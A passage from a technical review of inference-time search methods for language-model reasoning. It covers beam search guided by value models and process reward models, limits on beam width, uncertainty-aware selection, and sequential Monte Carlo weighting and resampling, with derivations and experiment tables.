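| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The losses were greatest on hard problems, where people most want search to help. They grew further when the test problems differed from the training data. When training covered only Levels 1 to 4, search with the value model trailed by 32.8 points on Level 5, up from 23.9.

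This comparison favors beam search because it matches the number of finished solutions, not the compute. With eight continuations per prefix, beam search generates about eight times as many steps as repeated sampling for the same number of solutions. A companion paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), reports GSM8K figures that allow a fairer comparison. A beam of width 1 covered 75.4% of problems, while eight independent solutions covered 84.7% with roughly the same amount of generation.

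However, coverage overstates how well repeated sampling works unless something can recognize the correct solution among the 32. A proof checker or a good set of software tests can do this, but a learned verifier often can't. In that case, a small set with a high share of correct solutions may give a better final answer than a large set with wider coverage. *Value-Guided Search* (2025) trained a value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces, used it to guide a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model block by block, and chose the answer by weighted vote. With 64 generations, this method averaged 45.7% on four sets of competition problems, and it scaled better than best-of-N or a plain majority vote. So search can still improve final accuracy when the budget is large.

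To find out why beam search fell behind in coverage, Yu and colleagues examined the problems it failed when run with the value model, a beam width of 8 and 64 candidates per step. They completed every candidate prefix 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called a prefix valid if any completion reached the correct answer. They attributed a failure to generation if some step produced no valid prefix, and to selection if valid prefixes were available but the search kept none.

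Selection accounted for 84% to 89% of the failures on GSM8K and 77% to 80% on MATH, depending on the base model. In most of the failures, then, the search had a usable prefix and deleted it. A perfect verifier would not necessarily have solved all of these problems. With 16 completions, even a weak prefix usually counts as valid, and if the search had kept it, a later step might still have produced nothing valid.

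Generating more candidates didn't fix this. When the team held the beam width at 8 and raised the number of candidates per step, coverage stayed flat or fell. They also looked at the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. Larger pools contained at least one valid first step for more problems, but the verifier was barely more likely to keep one, and sometimes less likely. Even when it could keep 16 candidates, it discarded every valid first step for some problems.

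Yu and colleagues got a larger improvement by drawing the eight survivors at random, with weights exp(λ · score), instead of taking the top eight. Sequential Monte Carlo uses a similar random draw as its basic step. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the selection kept at least one valid prefix.

| Inverse temperature λ | GSM8K | MATH | Level 5, trained on Levels 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
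| 10 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 |

At λ = 0.1, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to survive as one with a score of 0, so the draw is almost random. It still kept a valid prefix more often than taking the verifier's top eight did. One likely reason is that the top eight are often variations on the same idea, so they tend to be all valid or all invalid, whereas a random eight are more varied. The measure also favors variety, because it gives the same credit for one valid survivor as for eight. A search that drew almost at random at every step would gain almost nothing from the verifier, and the experiment did not test whether such draws raise coverage over a full search.

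### How selection favors overrated steps

A larger pool contains more wrong steps that the verifier might overrate. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use this to derive a limit on beam width. They consider one selection among n candidates, only one of which is correct. The correct candidate's true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ, and each score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

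The correct candidate gets a single error, which is zero on average. The best-scoring wrong candidate benefits from the largest of n − 1 errors. Call that largest error M. For any t > 0,

exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t·M)] ≤ (n − 1) · exp(t²σ²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential is convex. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, and each normal error contributes exp(t²σ²/2) on average. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

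E[M] ≤ log(n − 1)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log(n − 1))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Dalal and colleagues reach the same expression through extreme value theory, as an approximation for large n. Wrong candidates thus gain about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) just from their number. Setting this gain equal to Δ and solving for n gives the limit

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

In these experiments, a beam of width k samples k continuations from each of its k prefixes, so it chooses among n = k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore √n̂, rounded down.

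| Δ/σ | Limit on candidates n̂ | Limit on width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The limit grows exponentially with the square of Δ/σ, so a modest improvement in the verifier permits a much wider beam. Dalal and colleagues note that the limit is cautious, since beam search keeps k candidates and deletes the correct one only when at least k wrong ones outscore it. The approximation also overstates the gain in small pools. For 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.33σ, but the true average is 1.74σ. When Δ/σ = 2.33, the average gain reaches Δ at about 60 wrong candidates, not 15.

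The experiment compared two scoring methods at beam widths of 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One method used perplexity, which measures how improbable the generated text is under the base model (lower is better). The other used a PRM to score the latest step. At width 1, the search makes no selection. The table shows accuracy in percent.

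| Scoring and base model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity, Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| PRM, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| PRM, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| PRM, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

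The choice of scorer clearly matters. With the PRM, all three models did best at width 4, and with perplexity none gained more than 0.1 points. The evidence that wider beams did harm under perplexity is weaker. The standard error for Llama at width 4 is 3.4 points, so its loss of 5.4 points is only about one and a half standard errors, as is Mistral's loss.

These results also do not test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred the limits (1 for perplexity, at least 4 for the PRM) from the same accuracies that the formula was supposed to predict. The PRM results never reached a turning point. One subject and one random seed at width 4 took about a week on a single GPU, so wider beams required too much compute to run.

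The argument also has a gap. The formula compares the average score of the best wrong candidate with that of the correct one, but search helps if the top scorer is correct more often than a candidate picked at random. If Δ were zero, each of the n candidates would score highest with probability 1/n. Raising the correct candidate's score by any positive Δ can only make it score highest more often. So under the stated assumptions, the top scorer is correct more often than a random pick for every n, including those far above n̂.

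With Δ/σ = 1, where the limit is 2.6 candidates, the chances are as follows.

| Candidates | Top scorer is correct | Random pick is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 25% |
| 16 | 26% | 6% |

The top scorer's accuracy falls from 55% to 26% only because the model has one correct candidate regardless of pool size. In practice, a pool four times as large contains about four times as many correct candidates. If each candidate is correct with the same fixed probability, and the errors are normal and independent, a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct. A larger pool tends to have a higher top score, so its top scorer is more often correct. Such noise can make a wide beam wasteful, but not worse than no selection.

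Wider selection reduces accuracy only if the errors have some other pattern, such as a type of wrong step that the verifier consistently overrates. Suppose that 60% of candidates are correct, 30% are wrong with low scores, and 10% are wrong but score higher than all the others. The top scorer among n candidates is correct if the pool contains at least one correct candidate and no overrated one, which has probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ.

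| Width k | Candidates k² | Top scorer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 65% |
| 3 | 9 | 39% |
| 4 | 16 | 19% |

Accuracy rises a little and then collapses, much as it does when best-of-N exploits a reward model's mistakes. The verifier in this example ranks 90% of candidates perfectly, so its average error could look small, but the result depends on how often the base model writes the kind of step that the verifier overrates. Perplexity may well overrate some steps in this way, since a fluent, conventional step can have low perplexity and still be wrong.

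Dalal and colleagues trace one failure of this sort with Mistral on a biology question. Among 12 candidates, a path toward the wrong answer scored −3.041 and one toward the correct answer scored −3.050, so the search chose the first. They also collected 25 cases in which width 1 gave the correct answer and width 4 a wrong one, and report that the wrong path consistently scored higher. But any kind of noise would probably produce this result, because a search with width 4 picks its paths for their high scores and a search with width 1 doesn't.

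Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is to compare width 2 with width 1 on a small set of problems before using a wide beam, and to check how often the top two scores are nearly tied. With perplexity on the biology questions, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections. They also suggest subtracting the estimated gain, σ√(2 log(n − 1)), from the winning score, but haven't tried it. Subtracting the same amount from every score in a pool wouldn't change their order. To change the selection, a correction has to lower some scores more than others, which requires a way to tell which scores are less reliable.

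### Selection that uses the verifier's uncertainty

The companion paper by Yu, Li and Wang gives the verifier a way to express this distrust. Their value model represents each prefix as a vector x and draws a score

v = x·b + x·(W + W₀)·ζ,

where b is a vector of learned weights (not the beam width) and ζ is a vector of ten random numbers, drawn afresh for each scoring. The first term is an ordinary score. In the second, W₀ is a random matrix that never changes, and training adjusts W to cancel it. The cancellation works well for prefixes like those in the training data, so their scores hardly vary from draw to draw. For unfamiliar prefixes much of W₀ remains, and the scores spread out.

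To choose the survivors, the search draws one ζ, scores every candidate with it and keeps the top scorer. It then repeats this with a new ζ until it has enough different prefixes. This is a version of Thompson sampling, a bandit method that picks each option with roughly the probability that it is the best. Suppose prefix A has an average score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and prefix B has an average of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If their scores vary independently, B scores higher than A in about 31% of draws, whereas ordinary beam search would always rank A first.

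The researchers tested this on GSM8K with Mistral 7B, again with eight continuations per prefix. The table shows coverage in percent.

| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Search with ordinary scores | Search with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 75.4 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 90.5 |

With one survivor, random draws lowered performance by 7.6 points, because the search sometimes drops the highest-scoring prefix and has no other slot to keep it in. With 16 survivors, they closed nearly all of the gap by which ordinary search trails repeated sampling, but repeated sampling still needs far less generation. Random draws also handled large pools better than ordinary search, with coverage 5.5 points higher at 256 candidates per step and 16 survivors. Selection failures fell most, by 14%, where few of the candidates were valid.

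Another common bandit rule, the upper confidence bound, adds the standard deviation to the average score and keeps the highest totals. It did worse than ignoring uncertainty. In the example with A and B, the totals are 0.82 and 0.90, so the rule always ranks B higher. In an ordinary bandit problem, an uncertain arm loses this bonus after enough pulls. Beam search scores each prefix only once, so the bonus remains and can fill the beam with unfamiliar prefixes.

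Yu and colleagues say that uncertainty was ineffective on MATH, where their value model was poor. This fits how the method works, since the spread reflects whether the training data contained similar prefixes, not whether the model learned to score them correctly. If a common type of wrong step received high labels in training, the model overrates it with a small spread, and random draws rarely lower its rank. The correction can therefore miss systematic overrating, even though this is the kind of error that makes wide beams harmful.

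### A guarantee for beam search with sampled continuations

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove how many continuations beam search needs in order to keep the best output. They analyze a search that scores prefixes by the base model's own likelihood and uses a reward model only on finished outputs, so the result doesn't cover search guided by a PRM. The search has no access to the model's probabilities, so it samples m next tokens from each kept prefix and treats each token's frequency as its probability.

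Let C be one over the probability that the base model writes the right next token after a correct prefix. If that probability is never below 2%, C is at most 50. He and colleagues first show that ordinary beam search may need about C² samples per prefix. In their example, the right token has probability 1/C at each of the first two steps, and the remaining probability at the first step is spread over a huge number of wrong tokens. With m samples per prefix, any wrong token that appears has a sample frequency of at least 1/m, far above its true probability. After a wrong token, only two continuations are possible, each with probability 1/2.

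With C = 50 and m = 150, the correct two-token prefix has an estimated likelihood of about 1/2,500. Each accidental rival has an estimated likelihood of about 1/300, and there are more than enough rivals to fill the beam. He and colleagues prove that if m is at most C²/16, beam search loses the correct output at least half the time, for any width from 2 to m/2. The proof requires a vocabulary much larger than C⁴, which here is over six million tokens, more than real language models have. That requirement is more realistic when each step is a whole line of text.

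Their solution is to discard tokens whose frequency falls below a threshold, set just under the probability of the right token. This removes the accidental rivals, and the number of samples needed then grows roughly in proportion to C rather than C². For a horizon H, the probability of losing the correct output is at most

H · exp(−m/(2CH²)) + (2C/b) · exp(−κ²m/(48C)),

where C is now its largest value at any step. The first term covers cases in which the threshold removes the right token, and the second covers cases in which rivals push the correct prefix out of the beam. The width b appears only as a divisor in the second term, while m appears in both exponents, so sampling more continuations reduces the bound much faster than widening the beam does. For a fixed κ, the total number of samples grows with H³, whereas the chance of writing the whole correct output in one attempt can shrink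 exponentially with H.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that defines the constant κ. At every length t, the log-likelihood of the correct prefix must exceed that of every other prefix by at least κt. This includes prefixes that differ only in the last token, so the right token must be at least exp(κt) times as probable as any alternative. Anyone who could see the probabilities could then produce the correct output without a beam, by choosing the most probable token at each step. The requirement also becomes extreme in long outputs. With κ = 0.1, the right token at step 100 must be about 22,000 times as probable as the next best. Lowering κ to 0.01 reduces this ratio to 2.7 but makes the sample requirement in the second term 100 times larger.

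He and colleagues show that the bound still holds if up to j rivals at each length violate the assumption, as long as the beam is wider than j. The width b in the formula then becomes b − j. In this version, the beam is needed to keep a correct prefix that never ranks first but always stays near the top. They also give an example where no such condition holds and a beam of width 1 loses the correct output at least three quarters of the time, however many continuations it samples.

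In MR-BEN, ranking by perplexity barely helped any of the three models. It should have helped if correct prefixes were usually the most likely ones, so that assumption probably fails often on questions like MR-BEN's.

Even if the correct output stays in the beam to the end, the search fails if the reward model scores a wrong output higher. The bound on the total loss therefore includes a term 2√(C̄·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error and C̄ is one over the probability of generating the whole correct output in one attempt. If the right token has probability 0.8 at each of 40 steps, C̄ is about 7,500. With ε² = 0.01, the term is about 17. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound gives no information about the final accuracy. Huang, Block and colleagues proved a limit of the same form for best-of-N and similar methods, and He and colleagues show that it also applies to their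 filtered search. They also analyze a version that returns the most likely output in the beam, which removes the term but relies even more on the assumption about likelihood.

They tried the method with Qwen3-1.7B on 500 multiplications of 4 × 4 matrices, a task with a standard procedure, where the likely next step is often the right one. The probability of the right token isn't known in advance, so they set the threshold to a fixed fraction of the most frequent token's frequency. With 12 samples per prefix and a width of 2, the filtered search solved 38.8% of problems, ordinary beam search 37.2% and best-of-N 33.2%, at similar sampling budgets. The two beam searches differ by eight problems, which could easily be chance.

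| Width | No filter | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 47.2 | 30.2 |
| 8 | 53.6 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 30.0 |

The best filter adds between 1.4 and 3 points at each beam width. Widening the beam from 2 to 8 with no filter adds over 16 points, but requires several times as many samples. The strictest threshold almost eliminates the benefit of a wider beam, because few continuations other than the most frequent one pass the filter and the extra places in the beam stay mostly empty.

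## Sequential Monte Carlo: copying candidates in proportion to their scores

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) replaces beam search's hard cutoff with a random draw that favors higher-scoring candidates. With the right weights, the finished outputs approximate the target distribution even if the intermediate scores are wrong. Engineers have long used SMC in signal processing to estimate a hidden state from noisy measurements.

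### One round of extending, weighting and resampling

SMC holds N candidates and repeats three operations.

1. Extend: the base model adds one step to every candidate.
2. Weight: the verifier estimates the value of each new prefix. The candidate's weight is this estimate divided by the estimate for the prefix before the step, V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix).
3. Resample: the search draws N candidates from the current N, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Some candidates get several copies and others disappear. All the weights then return to 1.

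In the last round, the actual reward replaces the estimate. The search can then draw one output in proportion to the final weights, take a weighted vote, or return the output with the highest score.

The toy example with the letters a, b and c shows one round. For strings of three letters, the empty prefix has value 8/27, "a" and "b" each have value 4/9, and "c" has value 0. Suppose six candidates begin with a, a, b, b, c and c. The first four get the weight (4/9)/(8/27) = 1.5 and the last two get 0. Resampling gives each of the first four 1.5 copies on average, so there are again six candidates, none containing a c.

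The six weights average exactly 1. With exact values, the expected weight is 1 for any prefix, because a prefix's value is the mean of its continuations' values. A weight above 1 therefore means that the newest step improved the candidate's prospects. Earlier improvements have already led to extra copies of the candidate, so the weight excludes them.

### Why the weights are ratios

The ratio comes from importance sampling, a way to make samples from one distribution represent another. The target distribution is proportional to π_ref(y)·r(y), so complete outputs from the base model represent it once each has weight r(y). If good outputs are rare, though, nearly all of these weights are close to zero. SMC spreads the correction over the whole generation by giving every step its own intermediate target, proportional to

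π_ref(prefix) · V̂(prefix).

Suppose the candidates follow this distribution before a step. The base model extends them, which changes π_ref(old prefix) to π_ref(new prefix) but leaves the factor V̂(old prefix) unchanged. The next intermediate target has V̂(new prefix) instead, so the correction is V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix).

Write y₀ for the prompt alone and yₜ for the prefix after t steps. The product of an output's weights is

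V̂(y₁)/V̂(y₀) × V̂(y₂)/V̂(y₁) × … × r(y)/V̂(y_{H−1}) = r(y)/V̂(y₀).

Each intermediate estimate appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. V̂(y₀) is the same for every candidate, so only the final reward differs between them.

Resampling preserves this cancellation on average. Suppose six candidates share prefix A and six share prefix B. Both prefixes have a true value of 0.4, but the verifier scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.8, so resampling leaves four candidates with prefix A and eight with prefix B. If the next scores are correct and the true values haven't changed, A's descendants each get a weight of 0.4/0.4 = 1 and B's each get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The two groups then have equal total weight, and the next resampling restores six of each on average.

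The same error is more dangerous with only two candidates, one for each prefix. The expected numbers of copies are 0.67 for A and 1.33 for B, but two independent draws miss A with probability (2/3)², or 44%, and later scores can't bring A back. The cancellation is therefore reliable only with many candidates, and the number needed depends on the size of the errors.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, state the general result that the product of V̂(y₀) and the average weights from all rounds is an unbiased estimate of the base model's average reward Z. This holds for any number of candidates and any positive intermediate scores. However, the outputs follow the target distribution exactly only as the number of candidates goes to infinity.

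The intermediate scores must be positive, because a score of zero permanently removes a prefix that might have succeeded. The final reward also has to be exact. If a learned verifier supplies it, errors in the intermediate scores still cancel, but the verifier's final scores define the distribution being sampled, so outputs it scores too highly appear too often.

### Using the raw score at every step

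Many implementations skip the division and weight each candidate by its current score. The scores then no longer cancel, and the search aims at a distribution proportional to

π_ref(y) · V̂(y₁) · V̂(y₂) · … · r(y).

Suppose one candidate scores 0.9 at each of ten successive steps and another scores 0.8. Ratio weights favor the first by a total factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and this advantage disappears if both earn the same final reward. Raw scores favor it by a factor of 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2, and the common weight exp(score) favors it by exp(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7. The last two methods count the same early lead ten times. As a result, a solution whose decisive step comes late is copied less than one that scores well from the start, even if both are correct.

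Multiplying the scores makes sense if each one is the probability that the newest step is correct given that the earlier steps were, because the product is then the probability that every step is correct. If each score instead estimates the prefix's value, multiplying them counts the same prospects repeatedly.

Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) found this difference when they scored finished solutions in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Multiplying value estimates did poorly in every setting. Since each factor is at most 1, the product favors solutions with few steps. For example, five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, and ten multiply to 0.35. With a PRM trained to judge steps, the product did almost as well as the best rule, which used the lowest step score as the solution's score.

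SMC systems for language models differ in how they weight and resample candidates. Puri and colleagues describe multiplying each candidate's weight by its new score, but their pseudocode uses exp(score) for the current prefix alone. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) multiply the rewards for successive prefixes because their target distribution contains that product.

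| System | Weight for a new step | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Ratio of learned values, with the actual reward at the end | Multinomial, at every step or when few candidates share the weight |
| Feng and colleagues | Square root of the ratio of learned values | Stratified, at most five times |
| Puri and colleagues | exp(PRM score), in the pseudocode | Multinomial, at every step |
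| Giannone and colleagues | exp(PRM score), adjusted by a temperature in their own method | Systematic, at every step |
| Markovic-Voronov and colleagues | Product of the rewards for the newest tokens | When few candidates share the weight |

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) measures how many candidates share the weight. If the weights w₁, …, w_N sum to 1, then

ESS = 1/(w₁² + … + w_N²).

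The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when one candidate has all the weight. In the earlier four-prefix example, the misleading scores gave weights of 0.25, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10. Their squares sum to 0.315, so the ESS is 1/0.315, or about 3.2 out of 4. Giannone and colleagues give an example of near-collapse, with weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The ESS there is 1.08, and the chance that four independent draws all return the first candidate is 85%.

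The ESS can also show how strongly a weighting rule can favor some candidates over others. If a PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, exp(score) can give one candidate at most 2.72 times the weight of another, so the ESS after one such weighting is at least about 79% of N. Giannone and colleagues report much greater collapse, and they apply their remedy only when the ESS is at or below half of N. Their experiments must therefore have used a wider range of scores or carried weights over between rounds. Two systems that both use exp(score) can thus differ greatly in how fast they commit to a few candidates.

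### Multinomial and systematic resampling

Resampling itself adds randomness, and the amount depends on the scheme. Multinomial resampling makes N independent draws. With the weights above, prefix A gets one copy on average, but it gets none with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%. Systematic resampling uses evenly spaced marks with a single random offset, so it always gives A exactly one copy.

Douc and colleagues compare these with two other schemes. Residual resampling first gives each candidate the whole-number part of its expected number of copies, then fills the remaining places with independent draws. Stratified resampling lays the candidates out on a line, as systematic resampling does, but draws a separate random point in each of the N equal segments. In the four-prefix example, the schemes give the following chances that at least one of the four completions is correct.

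| Scheme | Misleading scores | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 0.731 | 0.902 |
| Residual | 0.774 | 0.917 |
| Stratified | 0.775 | 0.918 |
| Systematic | 0.775 | 0.918 |

When the scores are misleading, multinomial resampling does slightly worse than ignoring them and completing each prefix once, which succeeds with probability 0.744. All four schemes give every prefix the same average number of copies, so the loss comes entirely from the extra randomness.

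Douc and colleagues prove that residual and stratified resampling never have higher variance than multinomial resampling, but systematic resampling has no such guarantee. In their counterexample, two kinds of candidate alternate in the list. If one kind has 75% of the weight, the single offset decides whether it gets 50% or 100% of the places, however many candidates there are. Under multinomial resampling with 100 candidates, its share would have a standard deviation of only 4.3 percentage points.

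Shuffling the list first removes this problem, and Douc and colleagues think such cases are rare. In an SMC search, copies of the same prefix are usually adjacent rather than alternating. *Central limit theorem for the stratified resampling mechanism* (2023) cites another counterexample, in which systematic resampling fails to converge in a strict sense. Stratified resampling avoids these cases and did equally well in the four-prefix example, so it is the safer default.

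### How repeated resampling removes diversity

Particle impoverishment occurs when most candidates descend from a few ancestors. Multinomial resampling causes it even when all weights are equal, as random selection does in beam search. With eight equally weighted candidates, each has a (7/8)⁸, or 34%, chance of disappearing in each round.

To see how long this takes to eliminate all but one line of descent, trace the eight candidates backward. Once their lines have merged into k ancestors, the chance that two of these share a parent in the round before is roughly k(k − 1)/(2N). The expected wait for a merger is therefore 2N/(k(k − 1)) rounds. Adding the waits from k = N down to k = 2 gives

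2N(1 − 1/N),

which is 14 rounds for eight candidates and 62 for 32. If a solution has 20 steps and the search resamples after each, all eight finished solutions will typically share about their first six steps. Unequal weights make this happen sooner. Systematic resampling with equal weights would keep all eight lines, since each candidate would get exactly one copy.

The ESS doesn't reveal this loss. After resampling, all weights are equal, so the ESS is 8 out of 8 even if all eight candidates are copies of one prefix. To detect impoverishment, a search has to count distinct ancestors or compare the texts.

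Many implementations therefore resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold, such as half of N. Until then, they multiply each candidate's weight by its new one in every round. With ratio weights, the intermediate estimates cancel, so a scoring error that appears and disappears between two resamplings has no effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar results from this rule and from resampling at every step when they generated short stories. Feng and colleagues instead don't resample during the first 50 tokens, and they resample at most five times in total.

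A threshold can also delay useful pruning. In the four-prefix example, exact scores give weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, with an ESS of 2.3 out of 4. A threshold of 2 would leave all four prefixes in place, including the one that cannot succeed. Without later resampling, the chance of success would be 0.744 instead of 0.918. The ESS measures how unequal the weights are, but not whether the inequality is justified.

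Giannone and colleagues report that success on AIME 2025 rises with the effective sample size (ESS). With Qwen3-1.7B and four or eight particles, they found that the weights quickly became unequal during the first 50 steps, and ordinary particle filtering ended with mostly short answers. This fits their explanation that early collapse cuts off longer solutions. But part of the correlation may only reflect differences in difficulty, because if the candidates for an easy problem all score well, the ESS is high and the answer is probably right.

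Another response is to change the copies after making them. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues rewrite the last part of duplicated candidates with low rewards. A Metropolis–Hastings test then accepts or rejects each change at random, with a probability that preserves the chosen distribution. This makes copies differ again near their ends, but doesn't restore the beginnings of candidates that have disappeared.

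### Particle filtering with a process reward model

Puri and colleagues argue that SMC's main advantage over beam search is that it avoids early pruning. They give an example in which the first step of a correct solution scored lower than the first step of a wrong one, so a search with a hard cutoff would have discarded the correct solution.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier and a budget of 32 generations per problem. Best-of-N here sums the scores of solutions that share an answer. Each cell shows percent accuracy on MATH500, then the number of AIME 2024 problems solved out of 30.

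| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 54.4 (1) | 70.0 (3) | 79.6 (5) |
| Majority vote | 61.0 (2) | 79.6 (6) | 84.0 (4) |
| Weighted best-of-N | 69.2 (2) | 82.6 (4) | 83.0 (5) |
| Beam search | 76.2 (5) | 83.0 (4) | 86.9 (7) |
| DVTS | 76.6 (4) | 82.8 (5) | 84.6 (6) |
| Particle filtering | 79.3 (6) | 84.6 (7) | 87.7 (10) |

Particle filtering came first in every column, but its lead over the next best method on MATH500 was only 0.8 to 2.7 points. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2 points. On AIME, the lead was one to three problems.

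The gaps were larger with Llama models and a budget of 64. On MATH500, particle filtering reached 59.6% with Llama-3.2-1B, while DVTS reached 52.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 74.4% and 65.7%. To match particle filtering with a budget of 8, DVTS needed a budget of 32 with the smaller model and 128 with the larger one. Puri and colleagues therefore say their method scales 4 to 16 times faster. The comparison at budget 64 did not include ordinary beam search.

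The method also helped on questions outside mathematics, although the PRM was trained mainly on mathematics. With Llama-3.1-8B and 32 particles, it answered 84.2% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for best-of-N and 80.5% for beam search. On 150 questions about financial documents, it scored 70.3% with eight particles, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote, a difference of two or three questions.

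Giannone and colleagues later compared the methods on random sets of 128 problems from four mathematics benchmarks, using the same PRM. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, particle filtering scored 60.2% and beam search 62.5%, the reverse of the earlier order. With Qwen2.5-7B, particle filtering scored 70.3% and beam search 66.4%. Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, particle filtering scored higher in four, beam search scored higher in three, and they tied in one. The scores never differed by more than five problems, so this test doesn't establish that either method is better.

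These experiments don't directly test the early-pruning explanation, because none of them measured how often a correct prefix survived. Particle filtering also deletes prefixes permanently, but it does so randomly. Suppose that one of 32 candidates scores 0.5 and the others score 0.9, with exp(score) as the weight and multinomial resampling. In the first round, the low-scoring candidate disappears about half the time, and each of the others disappears 36% of the time. Most deletions in that round therefore come from the random draw rather than from differences in PRM scores. A resampling scheme with less randomness could keep good prefixes more often without extra computation.

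Puri and colleagues also state that the weighted accuracy of the particles is an unbiased estimate of accuracy under their target distribution. This can't hold for every number of particles if the weights sum to 1. With one particle, there is nothing to resample, so the expected accuracy is the base model's. Zhao and colleagues describe estimates with normalized weights as biased, and the bias shrinks as the number of particles grows.

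Splitting the particles into independent populations may also help. On 100 MATH500 questions with Llama-3.2-1B, Puri and colleagues found that several populations of 16 particles did better overall than a single population with the same total budget. As in DVTS, the split prevents one particle's descendants from taking over the whole search.

### Learning the intermediate scores with twisted SMC

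Twisted SMC trains a model to supply the intermediate scores that SMC needs. Statisticians call these scores twist functions because they bend each intermediate distribution toward outputs that will do well later. Zhao and colleagues prove that the ideal twist function is proportional to the value of the prefix. They contribute a method for learning it when only finished outputs have a reward.

Their contrastive method raises the scores of prefixes of outputs drawn from the target distribution and lowers the scores of prefixes that the current scores favor. If good outputs aren't too rare, training samples can be collected by generating many outputs and keeping the good ones. Otherwise, SMC with the current scores produces approximate samples, which are then reweighted using the actual reward. The training objective heavily penalizes low scores on prefixes that lead to good outputs, which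 is meant to keep the search from pruning them because of mistakes early in training.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model. The target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, which can take hundreds of thousands of ordinary samples to find. Reweighting finished stories from the base model generally found none. Resampling with the learned scores came close to the target distribution but required many candidates.

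They then used the scores to choose each token, with probability proportional to the base model's probability for the token times the score of the prefix that token would create. This needed orders of magnitude fewer candidates, and resampling no longer made a difference. So good scores are most useful while the model is still choosing the next step. The method works for single tokens because one network can score the whole vocabulary at once, but it isn't feasible when each step is a full line of mathematics because there are too many possible lines.

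The training method also mattered. On three tasks, Zhao and colleagues measured how far token-by-token sampling was from the target, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For toxic stories, the divergence was 1.11 with the contrastive method and 3.24 with a classifier trained on completions from the base model. Predicting the outcome of completions, as this classifier does, is also a common way to train PRMs. It had the largest divergence of the four ways of learning scores on all three tasks. The models were small and the texts were short, so the order may differ for mathematical reasoning.

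Feng and colleagues applied twisted SMC to mathematics, with whole reasoning steps and the base model making all the proposals. They show that the value itself is then not the best intermediate score. Suppose that prefixes occur with probability p, have value V and get the score ψ. The number of candidates at a prefix is proportional to p·ψ. A fraction V of them succeed, and each success has a weight proportional to 1/ψ. The average squared weight is then proportional to

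(Σ p·ψ) · (Σ p·V/ψ),

which is smallest when ψ is proportional to √V. For two equally common prefixes with values of 0.9 and 0.1, scores equal to V give them 90% and 10% of the candidates. Square roots give them 75% and 25%, and reduce the variance of the final weights by 40%. The weaker prefix gets more candidates because otherwise its rare successes would each carry a very large weight.

This result concerns accurate sampling from the target distribution, not the chance of finding one correct answer. Still, the square root did better in the test on MATH500 with Llemma-7B. Scores from a PRM trained on a different model's completions did worse than scores from one trained for the model in use. A PRM that scored the correctness of steps didn't help generation, because it doesn't measure how likely the base model is to finish the solution.

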